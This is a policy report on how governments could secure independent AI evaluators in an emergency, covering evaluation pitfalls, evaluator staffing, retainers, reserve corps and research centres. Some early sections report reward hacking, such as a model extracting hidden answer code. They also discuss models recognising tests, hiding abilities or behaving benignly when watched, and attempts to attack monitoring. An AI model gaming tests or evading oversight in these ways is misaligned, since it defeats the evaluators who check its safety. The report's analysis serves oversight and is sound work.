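A team short of time may underestimate what a model can do. If UK AISI had stopped every Zero Energy run at five hours, it would have recorded 12 failures and no jump, because even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took slightly longer. A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness for the June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A team without such help should report a failure as inconclusive until it has tried several set-ups.

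Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that can recognise tests could appear benign to evaluators and act otherwise once in use. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that the company is losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Redwood's Alex Mallen is less worried about today's systems. He sees fairly strong evidence that when they cheat on tasks, they aren't pursuing a goal beyond the task.

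Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't show how often it recognises a test. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing it down. Finding out which takes access to the model's internal signals and probably more than a few days. METR likewise says it could become more concerned if future models show much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

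A model that recognises a test does less damage to a first report on its abilities than to one on its behaviour. It can hide an ability by performing badly, but it can't complete a break-in beyond its abilities unless it cheats. Ministers can therefore rely more on a verified success than on a record of good behaviour.

A test can also be too easy to show which model is more capable. Both Astra models succeeded in every Zero Energy run they finished. Very hard tasks, on the other hand, may be impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken through the specified flaw, and METR traces much of the cheating in July to those tasks. In some of UK AISI's July runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. A team that picks hard tasks in a hurry may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a capability, or provoke behaviour it would not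 otherwise have seen.

These problems are worse for agents than for chatbots. In their report on a workshop held by Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) conclude that many existing methods are poorly suited to systems that act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals.

### One model and three results

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a headline number can depend on a scoring decision. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* adds that the time horizon isn't a universal measure of a model's performance.

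To find the horizon, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%.

METR had evidence that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts.

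| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far outside the test's reliable range |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks it solves 30% properly, cheats on 35% and fails the rest. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate on the long tasks is 30%, and the curve through the two points gives a horizon of about 7 hours. If the cheating runs are excluded, the rate rises to 30/65, or 46%, and the horizon to about 13 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 65% and the horizon is about 47 hours, almost three times the length of the longest task. The runs are the same in all three cases,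 but the curve depends heavily on a few long tasks, so relabelling some of them changes the horizon substantially.

Leaving the cheating out seems the fairest option, but it removed all the data on several of METR's most informative long tasks. This is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have, although finding and exploiting a hidden flaw in a test does show some ability.

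METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but an official might still be able to use them. If a decision depended on whether the model could do a task that takes a working day, all three estimates would suggest that it could, though the lowest interval extends below eight hours. If the decision depended on a task that takes a 40-hour week, METR's usual rule would suggest that the model couldn't do it and the other two would suggest that it could, so the official would need different evidence.

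METR did judge that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that the model wouldn't allow full automation of AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Neither would help much after a capability jump, because a jump breaks the trend and a government that calls in outside evaluators wants more than the developer's own scores.

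### What to build beforehand

In September 2026, soon after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outsiders access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considered how to make the results useful. The Hugging Face investigation supports the title's argument. The investigators had access from the first evening but did not have data complete enough to support a confident account until more than two weeks later.

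Access gives evaluators evidence when they can connect what they saw to a particular claim. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats evaluations as scientific experiments and asks what each one measured and which claims that supports. For instance, a test with the safeguards switched off supports a claim about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, but not about what a customer could do with the public version. Officials could ask retained evaluators to answer both questions in every report.

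UK AISI made a related complaint in July 2025 about tests for scheming, in which evaluators look for signs that a model is secretly working against its users. It found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Defenders replied that extreme scenarios help identify real dangers, even if they don't show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. In an emergency, ministers need tests of both extreme scenarios and ordinary use, but the report must state which kind produced each finding. The team should also write down what it expects before each test. For example, if the jump on Zero Energy reflects general hacking skill, the model should also defeat a network with a different design.

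Evaluators have to do most of this work before they are called in. The routine testing of new models suggested earlier would also supply results for comparison, which may be impossible to collect later if the developer has withdrawn the older model. Evaluators should check that a person can solve each task in the permitted way, and keep some tasks that no current model can solve.

The team should also settle its rules on cheating and time limits before it sees a result. Otherwise an evaluator under pressure could choose the rule that gives the expected answer, perhaps without realising it. Given METR's experience with Sol, the sensible rule is to publish the results under all three treatments, along with the number of suspect attempts.

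Much of the delay at OpenAI came from deciding which data to collect. The investigators sent a detailed request on the night of 3 August. OpenAI went ahead with the existing data because gathering the rest would take substantial extra time, and a nearly complete set arrived only on 15 August. A government could attach a standard request to its testing agreement, listing the records to preserve and a simple way to check a sample for completeness. The developer could then start collecting on the day of the call.

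AISI is changing its tests after the July incident. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test and finer controls on internet access. It now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what the model could do. A retainer should require similar protections and have someone inspect them during exercises, because the people setting up an emergency test will be too rushed to design them.

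AI agents will probably do much of the reading in any large investigation, so evaluators need to know how often these tools miss things. They could hide known misconduct in 50 old transcripts and see how many cases the tool finds. If it finds 40, officials would know that the tool might miss one case in five in a real emergency, so a search that finds nothing would not rule out misconduct. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the tool's model and, where possible, use a model from a developer other than the one under investigation.

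Evaluators could all use some of the same tools. Brookings is running a project with Carnegie Mellon to produce standard benchmarks, open-source evaluation tools and technical sandboxes, which are closed environments for running tests safely. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, also calls for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now heads the company Axiomatic AI, argues that AI is improving faster than people's capacity to check it. To keep test questions secret, evaluators can share the software that runs and records a test but not the tasks themselves.

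In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results on proprietary models easier to trust. If the method proves reliable, a government could test a proprietary model within hours while both the test and the model stay secret. Like CAISI's work with OpenMined, it would best suit fixed lists of questions.

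The standby fee in the earlier example wouldn't pay for all of this. Governments would have to fund new tests separately, and could save money by commissioning them together and letting each retained team use them.

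## Whether there are enough evaluators to add capacity

The organisations that specialise in testing advanced AI are small, and since September 2026 they have promised a growing share of their staff to AI companies. A retainer signed now would add capacity only if the evaluator still had skilled people available when the government needed them.

### How many people there are

METR's staffing figures are the clearest. It had about 30 people in all in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In late November its website named 25 technical and seven operations staff, and listed its leaders and policy team separately.

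METR's income has grown much faster than its staff. In August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors often spread such commitments over several years, so the $71 million isn't a yearly budget.

| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff (November 2026) | About $71 million in commitments over six months (August 2026) |
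| Apollo Research | Total not found; six people assigned to OpenAI | Not found |
| Transluce | Not found | Not found |
| SecureBio | Not found | Not found |
| Redwood Research | Not found | Not found |
| Irregular | Not found | Not found |
| FAR.AI | Not found | Not found |
| Vals AI | About 30 (October 2026), up from eight earlier in the year | $40 million funding round (August 2026) |
| CAISI | Not found | $10 million a year (November 2026) |
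| UK AISI | Not found | About $80 million a year, judging by CAISI's budget |

"Not found" doesn't mean an organisation keeps the figure secret. The list also leaves out some evaluators. Speakers at the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR helped set up, included people from the research organisation RAND and from AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies.

A government can't just add up the rows, because the organisations do different work. Vals AI builds tests of how well models do tasks in particular industries, which is a different job from finding out whether a model can attack a power company. Apollo's specialists in deception couldn't replace SecureBio's biologists if a model's biological skill jumped.

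In six months METR attracted commitments worth seven times the annual budget of CAISI, the US government's own testing body, so an American agency that asked METR for help would be turning to the better-funded organisation.

### Who already has a claim on them

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to several other organisations.

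Six people are nearly a quarter of METR's named technical staff, and METR has other work. ITPro reports that METR will run two assessments at OpenAI, one of alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and one of monitoring. In October and November, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, along with the results of a test in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system.

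Some of this work takes a long time. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying some of her colleagues had worked for months on a single investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

Three more organisations have committed staff to work at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months there investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, which studies model behaviour, planned to start six weeks on site in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the two organisations intend a more complete assessment in early 2027. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models at OpenAI during training runs, according to ITPro.

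UK AISI's Zero Energy result came when outside evaluators were hard to get. METR had a team at Anthropic and two assessments to run at OpenAI, Apollo had committed six people to OpenAI, and Transluce was due to begin work there.

The evaluators already inside OpenAI were there to study alignment, whereas British ministers needed to know about hacking. The evaluators would have had the advantage of passes, laptops and some knowledge of the company's systems. However, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that OpenAI's assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

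Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and the agreement stops Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A government couldn't redirect these staff to its own questions without OpenAI's consent.

One evaluator may not be able to replace another. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, which could rule out people who recently left it. These rules protect secrets and independence, but they leave fewer people who can work on any particular model.

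New laws and voluntary promises add to the demand.

| Source of demand | What it calls for | Staff it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programme | Evaluators with several levels of access, up to that of an employee | Model evaluators, biologists, consultants |
| OpenAI's programme | Four outside organisations working on alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Model evaluators |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Outside auditors or evaluators for six companies | Auditors and model evaluators |
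| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of each large developer | Compliance auditors with some technical knowledge |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state framework for independent verification organisations, and a register of AI auditors | Auditors and model evaluators |
| The EU's code of practice | Qualified independent evaluators for companies that sign | Model evaluators |

These demands don't all require the same people. Consulting firms can do much of an Illinois audit by examining documents and interviewing staff, which doesn't require knowing how to get the best performance out of a new model. The embedded programmes need people with that skill, and so does a government facing a capability jump.

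Two California bills, which Governor Newsom signed in September, could also help a government find evaluators. The policy non-profit Fathom promotes the idea of verification organisations, private groups that a government licenses to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A register would show an agency who offers such services, but not who is free in the week it needs them.

The accord alone could require all the available evaluators. If each of its six signatories hosted a team as large as METR's six-person team at Anthropic, they would need 36 embedded evaluators, more than METR's entire technical staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that even "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal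 documents.

### How many would come

A simple formula gives the number of people an organisation could send:

people available = technical staff × share with the right skills and clearance × share not already committed

METR is the only specialist evaluator in the table with a published count of technical staff, which is 25. The estimate here assumes that half of them have the right skills for a particular emergency and that only a fifth have both the skills and a security clearance. Both shares are guesses, and the second may be too high. Citizenship is one barrier to a clearance, and the Institute for Law and AI warns that the rules on past drug use may also disqualify or discourage some candidates, especially from areas like Silicon Valley, which is near METR's office in Berkeley.

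The last share excludes the six people at Anthropic and another four assumed to be taken up by the OpenAI assessments, which leaves 15 of the 25, or 60%. If developers and other governments claim ten of those 15 in the week of the jump, five of the 25 remain, or 20%.

| | Quiet week (60% free) | Developers call too (20% free) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified work (50% suitable) | 25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 7.5 people | 25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 people |
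| Classified work (20% suitable) | 25 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 3 people | 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1 person |

On these assumptions, METR could staff a five-person team for unclassified work in a quiet week. If developers needed its help at the same time, it could send only half a team, or one person if the work also required a security clearance.

By the formula, an organisation needs 5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6), or about 17, technical staff to send five people for unclassified work in a quiet week. If developers also call on it, it needs 50. Any organisation smaller than METR would probably struggle to promise a full team in the week when a government most needed one.

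These estimates may still be too high. The formula treats skill and availability as unrelated, but developers also want the most skilled people. If all ten of METR's committed staff were among the 12 or 13 with the right skills, only two or three would be left, even before anyone else asked for their help.

A retainer can improve the last share in the formula, because the evaluator promises that named people will leave other work when the government calls. That promise is worth more than the legal paperwork, but it doesn't add evaluators, since the same five people move from another client to the government. The public benefits if they leave a routine review to work on an emergency, but might not if they leave a developer that is trying to contain its own agents.

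An evaluator could also promise the same staff to several clients. If the United States, Britain and the EU each retained five METR researchers, METR would have promised 15 people with the right skills when it had 12 or 13 at most. A retainer should therefore state how many other clients can call on the same named people, and which client has priority. Governments that agreed to share one team and its findings would avoid the problem.

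The calculation so far includes evaluators who would have come without a retainer. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI in July without a standby fee, and CNBC reports that METR took no payment for the work. METR also advises the EU's AI Office and works with UK AISI. An organisation whose mission is to warn the public about dangerous AI would probably help a government that asked, if it could.

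If METR would have sent two people anyway, a five-person retainer would add only three. At the illustrative $375,000 a year, with one emergency every two years, the government pays $750,000 per emergency, or $150,000 for each person who comes and $250,000 for each person added. The retainer may also bring all five sooner, and on terms the government has already settled.

The Institute for Law and AI expects that, without shared information, government agencies could also compete with each other for the same few experts during a crisis. It recommends that each agency first list its own staff's AI security skills and clearances. This would cost little and help the agency estimate how much outside help it needs.

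### Larger contractors

If there are too few specialist evaluators, governments could turn to larger firms. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. An administration that refused to use METR for that reason would have to leave METR's staff out of its count of available evaluators.

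Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Eric Syphard, its head of AI, says many evaluations look only at performance and leave out how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary. His criticism suggests that contractors could bring useful habits from ordinary software testing. Military contractors also tend to have experience with government contracts and many staff with security clearances.

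A large contractor may not be able to send more evaluators than METR. If it has 1,000 engineers, 1% of them can evaluate a leading AI model, and half of those are free, it can send five people, no more than METR could send in a quiet week. But the contractor can increase the share who are qualified by training people who already have clearances, whereas METR would have to recruit people with clearances.

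Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes another arrangement, the company's partnership with CAISI, in which Scale builds and runs the tests while the government supplies subject experts and interprets the results. Scale argues that governments should commission evaluations in the most dangerous fields before an emergency, and that this would need no new law or agency. The company would profit from such commissions, but Zero Energy took five months to build, which supports Scale's point about timing.

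This division of work works well for preparing tests, but less well in an emergency when the government lacks its own experts. Scale also says it has run similar partnerships with Britain, South Korea and other governments, so it too might receive several calls at once. AI companies have started to hire large contractors as well. Anthropic announced in September that it would embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards, according to CNBC.

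Large and small organisations could work together through consortia or subcontracting, which Brundage and colleagues suggest where a single auditor lacks the necessary range of skills. A large contractor could supply security-cleared engineers, secure premises and project managers, while METR or SecureBio supplied the specialists. But a government might sign retainers with three large contractors and discover in the emergency that all three relied on the same SecureBio team. It should therefore ask each contractor to name its subcontractors' staff as well as its own.

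### What AI agents could add

AI agents can do some of an evaluator's work, including running tests, reading transcripts and writing code. METR thought that its investigators couldn't have finished the Hugging Face work in time without the agents, even though they made errors.

The gain depends on how much of the work people still have to do:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (human share + agents' share ÷ agents' speed)

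If agents do 60% of the work ten times as fast as a person, the whole job goes about 2.2 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06)). The 2.5 people METR has available in a busy week could then do the work of about five. Even infinitely fast agents would make the job only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still do the other 40%.

Checking the agents' work reduces the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If checking takes people another 15% of the original working time, the speed-up falls to about 1.6 times.

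Better agents should do a larger share of the work and need less checking, but they also give evaluators more to assess. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in its investigation at Anthropic that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). If models improve twice as fast, tests go out of date sooner, and an evaluator who works twice as fast may only keep up.

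Agents could also help governments by letting their own staff do more without calling in outside help. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it has released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of evaluations, for others to use, and that at least one government unit uses it. Any agency can use such a tool in a crisis even if every METR researcher is busy, though its staff would need to practise with it first.

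### Whether money makes the field grow

Supporters of retainers can reply that the shortage is temporary. If governments paid evaluators steadily, more people would enter the field and the formula would start from a larger number.

METR's experience gives some reason to doubt that there are enough evaluators. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in September that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR, at least, is mainly short of people, and a standby fee of $300,000 would hardly change how many it can hire, since that is about 0.4% of the $71 million that donors recently committed.

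METR has still grown. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that it was "investing heavily in hiring", and by June it reported strong interest from candidates and had recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes. Some of the growth came from giving full-time jobs to contractors who already worked for METR, which adds less capacity than hiring new people. An Anthropic employee who recently joined METR added to the number of independent evaluators, but a researcher who moved there from Redwood, another independent group, would not.

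Vals AI has grown from eight people to about 30 in a year, which shows that an evaluator can expand quickly with enough money. But it is a for-profit company that can offer shares to its employees, and its industry benchmarks may require more common skills than attacking a developer's monitoring system does. Governments would probably see routine testing grow faster than the rare skills an emergency requires.

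Public money could make more difference to a small organisation than to METR. A group with a budget of $1 million could use a $300,000 fee to hire one or two people if it expected the fee to continue. A government that wants the field to grow should therefore offer multi-year contracts, including to newcomers. It shouldn't count the people a newcomer plans to hire as capacity until they have passed an exercise.

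Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without lowering standards, and propose an accreditation programme with several grades and endorsements for particular specialities. Such a programme would also help an agency estimate the share of each organisation's staff with the right skills, which is now largely guesswork.

New laws could give evaluators steady work even if governments paid for none of it. In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes a role for independent verification organisations. But developers would fill the new evaluators' time, as they do with existing evaluators. More evaluators would make emergency help easier to find only if some of their time stayed free, and a government would still have to pay for that.

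### The same money spent on permanent staff or reservists

The money for a retainer could pay for permanent staff instead. If a government specialist costs $250,000 a year, including benefits, equipment and office costs, the $375,000 for the illustrative retainer would pay for one and a half specialists, who would work about 330 days a year between them. The retainer buys 100 days of preparation and, on average, 25 days of emergency work.

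The comparison changes in the week of a jump. Over five working days, one and a half specialists provide 7.5 person-days of work, while a retained team of five provides 25 if everyone comes. The retainer therefore provides more emergency help on average if each person has more than a 30% chance of coming (7.5 ÷ 25). The chance should be higher than that if the retainer includes a real promise of priority, but it could be lower under a zero-hour contract in a busy week.

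This calculation leaves out some benefits of permanent staff. They can build tests all year, learn what normal progress looks like and judge whether a contractor's report is sound. They can also handle classified material every day and don't work for AI companies. If a government has no one who can read the record of a test run, it should hire a few permanent staff with that skill before it pays anyone a standby fee.

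The Institute for Law and AI doubts that permanent hiring can meet the whole need, because keeping hundreds of specialists would be expensive and people outside government usually have the most current knowledge. These are good reasons not to hire hundreds of people, but weaker reasons not to hire ten. Ten specialists at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million, a quarter of CAISI's budget, though the agency would still have to persuade them to accept government pay.

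The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts from companies, universities and non-profits in advance, train them together, and call them up as temporary officials. They would receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The institute suggests that the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST could host the corps. It thinks the corps might be the only one of its six recommendations that could meet the need alone.

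| | Retainer | Permanent staff | Reserve corps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What $375,000 a year buys | Five people on call | One and a half specialists | About 20 reservists, with some money left for call-outs |
| People at work in the first week | Up to five | One and a half | Eight, if 40% can come |
| Work between emergencies | Drills and some upkeep of tests | Full-time testing | Ten days of training each |
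| Main weakness | Other clients want the same people | Hard to recruit at government pay | Employers may not release people |

The figures for the corps are based on a cost of $15,000 a year for each reservist, which covers ten training days at $1,000 each and $5,000 for vetting and administration. They leave out the office that would run the corps, whose two permanent staff would cost $500,000. That is more than the whole sum available, so a corps of 20 makes little sense. A corps of 200 would cost about $3.5 million a year, including the office. If 40% of those reservists answered a call, the corps would supply 80 people, far more than any evaluator could send.

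The corps can also include people whom a retainer with METR or Apollo wouldn't cover, such as AI companies' safety researchers, some of whom would be available when the jump happened at another company. But reservists would be officials, so those who own shares in an AI company might have to sell them or get a waiver. The government would also have to keep the developer's employees from assessing its model.

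A reserve corps would take much longer to set up than a retainer, and its job protections would probably need an act of Congress. An agency could sign retainers in the meantime and use the same exercises and clearance process for both. Some METR and Redwood researchers would be obvious candidates for the corps, so the agency should keep a single list to avoid counting anyone twice.

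## What universities and federally funded research centres can contribute

Counts of specialist evaluators leave out most university researchers who study AI systems. Universities can offer a government two kinds of help, and Carnegie Mellon offers both. Its ordinary laboratories do research that professors propose and outside funders pay for. Its Software Engineering Institute (SEI) works mainly for the Defense Department under a long-term agreement, which makes it a federally funded research centre. SEI spent $147 million of federal research money in the 2024 fiscal year. In September 2024 the Commerce Department gave Carnegie Mellon $6 million to set up a research centre, outside SEI, for AI testing.

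### Centres that work for a sponsor

Twelve agencies sponsor the 41 federally funded research centres in the United States, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a briefing for Congress (Gallo, 2026). The centres originated in the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly. Contractors run the centres, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring don't apply to them.

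A federally funded research centre may see sensitive government data and confidential company data that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, it must be free of organisational conflicts of interest, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation bars it from competing with companies for federal contracts. *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025), published by MITRE, which runs six of the centres, describes their work as closely associated with inherently governmental functions. Much of a retained evaluator's work would fall into the same category.

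This special access could make it easier to share a developer's secrets with outsiders. Congress ordered a three-year pilot that gave the centres streamlined access to sensitive data held by the Defense Department, according to GAO. A testing body would still need the developer's consent if its agreement limited who could see the model.

University-affiliated research centres are a similar arrangement that only the Defense Department uses. There are 15, including the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They are freer than federally funded centres to compete for public and private work, so an agency should check them more carefully for ties to AI developers. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* says that university-affiliated centres agree to limit their operations to avoid conflicts of interest.

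| | Ordinary laboratory | University-affiliated centre | Federally funded centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants and contracts for particular projects | Usually over $6 million a year from a defence sponsor, without competition | A contract with its sponsor, renewable for up to five years at a time |
| What a funder can ask at short notice | Nothing outside the project, unless the contract allows it | New tasks in its agreed field | New projects within its mission, once the sponsor approves |
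| Secure rooms and cleared staff | Rare | Common | Common, especially at defence centres |

More than half of the Defense Department's justifications for giving contracts to a federally funded research centre without competition cite quick response, according to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), sponsors reviewing a centre should also assess its ability to respond quickly and whether its expertise is up to date.

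New work ordinarily takes longer to arrange than this suggests. The sponsor must approve each project before it goes on the contract and decide that only that centre can meet the need. In 2022 SEI and MIT Lincoln Laboratory received their projects through task orders that the government issued once a year. An agency that wants either centre on call should get the sponsor to approve a broad order for urgent AI assessments in advance.

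Congress also limits the staff time that the Defense Department can use at its ten centres. The limit for 2021 was 6,053 staff-years, and the figures for individual centres in GAO's profiles add up to exactly that, so the department had nothing in reserve. Defence officials told GAO in 2018 that demand far exceeded the limit and that they had to postpone work to later years. A call-out of five people for ten days would use only about 0.2 of SEI's 203 staff-years, but SEI would have to take those people off another project.

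The Defense Department's limit doesn't cover work for other agencies, so CAISI could order an assessment from SEI without using the department's allowance. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2022) publishes a guide for sponsors from outside the department. But a centre may do such work only if the private sector can't, and a rival evaluator such as METR could argue that private evaluators are able to do the assessment.

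CAISI has a more direct route through its parent agency, NIST, which sponsors the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. MITRE runs the center, which spent $23.6 million in 2024, more than twice CAISI's annual budget. If NIST's agreement with MITRE covers tests of how well AI models can hack, or if NIST can widen it to do so, CAISI wouldn't need the Defense Department's approval.

Research centres can also be cheaper by the day. MIT Lincoln Laboratory charges no fee above its costs, and neither did SEI in 2022. In 2021 the Defense Department spent about $412,000 per staff-year at SEI ($83.7 million ÷ 203). A staff-year is 1,810 hours, or 226 eight-hour days, so a day cost about $1,800, compared with the $3,000 assumed earlier for a retained evaluator. Prices have risen since, and an agency would probably also have to pay for training.

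A standing team of five at SEI would cost about $2.1 million a year, seven times the illustrative standby fee. The team would test models every week, much as GRS's engineers work on reactor safety between accidents.

### What ordinary laboratories add

Universities and federally funded research centres employ people whom AI evaluators find hard to hire. If a model suddenly became much better at designing proteins, officials would want biochemists and virologists to judge whether its designs would work. University security researchers could tell them whether a model had found a new kind of attack or repeated a published one. Measurement specialists, including statisticians and psychologists who design exams, could check whether a model's test score supports the claim officials want to make.

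Biology laboratories can also run wet-lab trials, in which some people do real laboratory tasks with a model's help and others do them without it. These trials show whether novices can carry out what a model tells them, which a set of written questions can't. They also take far too long for an emergency. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed without the model, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

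n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where *p* is the average success rate (0.15) and *d* is the difference (0.10). This gives about 204 people per group, or more than 400 in all. Each would need safety training, supervision and a place at the bench, and an ethics committee would have to approve the trial.

A government should therefore pay for wet-lab trials before it needs the results. Researchers could also record each model's score on written biology tests. When a new model appeared, evaluators could compare its score with those of models that had or hadn't helped people in the laboratory. The comparison would be rough but ready in a day.

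Openly released models suit universities best, because university laboratories can test them and publish the results without anyone's permission. Several laboratories could test the same model in the same week, which would help officials see whether a surprising result depends on one team's methods.

### Obstacles to putting a laboratory on call

The right to publish matters to universities for legal as well as academic reasons. US export rules exempt fundamental research (broadly, research the university is free to publish), so foreign students can take part without an export licence. A laboratory that lets a sponsor block publication can lose the exemption. Stanford generally refuses research that requires secrecy, and MIT does its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory instead of on campus. Universities often accept a short delay, commonly 30 to 90 days, while a sponsor checks a paper for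 the sponsor's confidential information. A retainer that set publication 60 days after the report would fall within that range.

Classified work also excludes many university researchers. Foreign students on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, and they generally can't get security clearances. A professor could split the laboratory into cleared and uncleared teams, but some of its best researchers might then be unable to see the results they were helping to explain.

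Professors usually can't sign an assessment contract themselves. The university's contracting office does, after negotiating overheads, liability and ownership of the results, which can take months. Many public universities also can't legally promise to cover another party's losses, and a developer may want that promise before it hands over a model without safeguards. A master agreement with the university, signed before any emergency, would settle these points for every laboratory on campus.

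Universities commonly let professors spend about one day a week on outside consulting. At that rate, five professors would provide ten person-days during a two-week call-out, compared with 50 from a retained team of five working full time. A government can pay a university to release professors from teaching, but departments plan their courses months ahead. Research staff without teaching duties would be easier to call out.

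Graduate students do much of the experimental work, but a student who spends a month on a secret assessment may have no results to use in a thesis. Students may also not feel free to refuse a supervisor's request. The retainer should name staff scientists and engineers, and make student participation voluntary.

Computing power is another limit, because researchers often share university clusters and wait their turn. A laboratory testing a developer's model would mostly need credits, but METR used $400,000 worth at OpenAI, more than many laboratories receive in a year from a typical grant. Britain has partly addressed the shortage with Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 specialised chips, and UK AISI can use it.

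Developers' secrecy terms can make all of these problems worse. A company may forbid any mention of an unreleased model, or object to a researcher who plans to spend the summer at a rival. Government secrecy is a separate problem. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that academic researchers can't know the government's hacking threshold, how it was set or how consistently the NSA applies it. A laboratory could therefore show that a model hacks better than its predecessor, but not whether it crosses that threshold.

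### Academic work for the testing bodies

The testing bodies and their parent departments already work with academics, mostly on research that takes a year or more.

| Arrangement | Date | Money | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department and Carnegie Mellon | September 2024 | $6 million | A centre for research on testing AI systems |
| UK AISI's grants on risks to society | Opened October 2024 | £4 million in the first round, up to £200,000 each | About 20 research projects |
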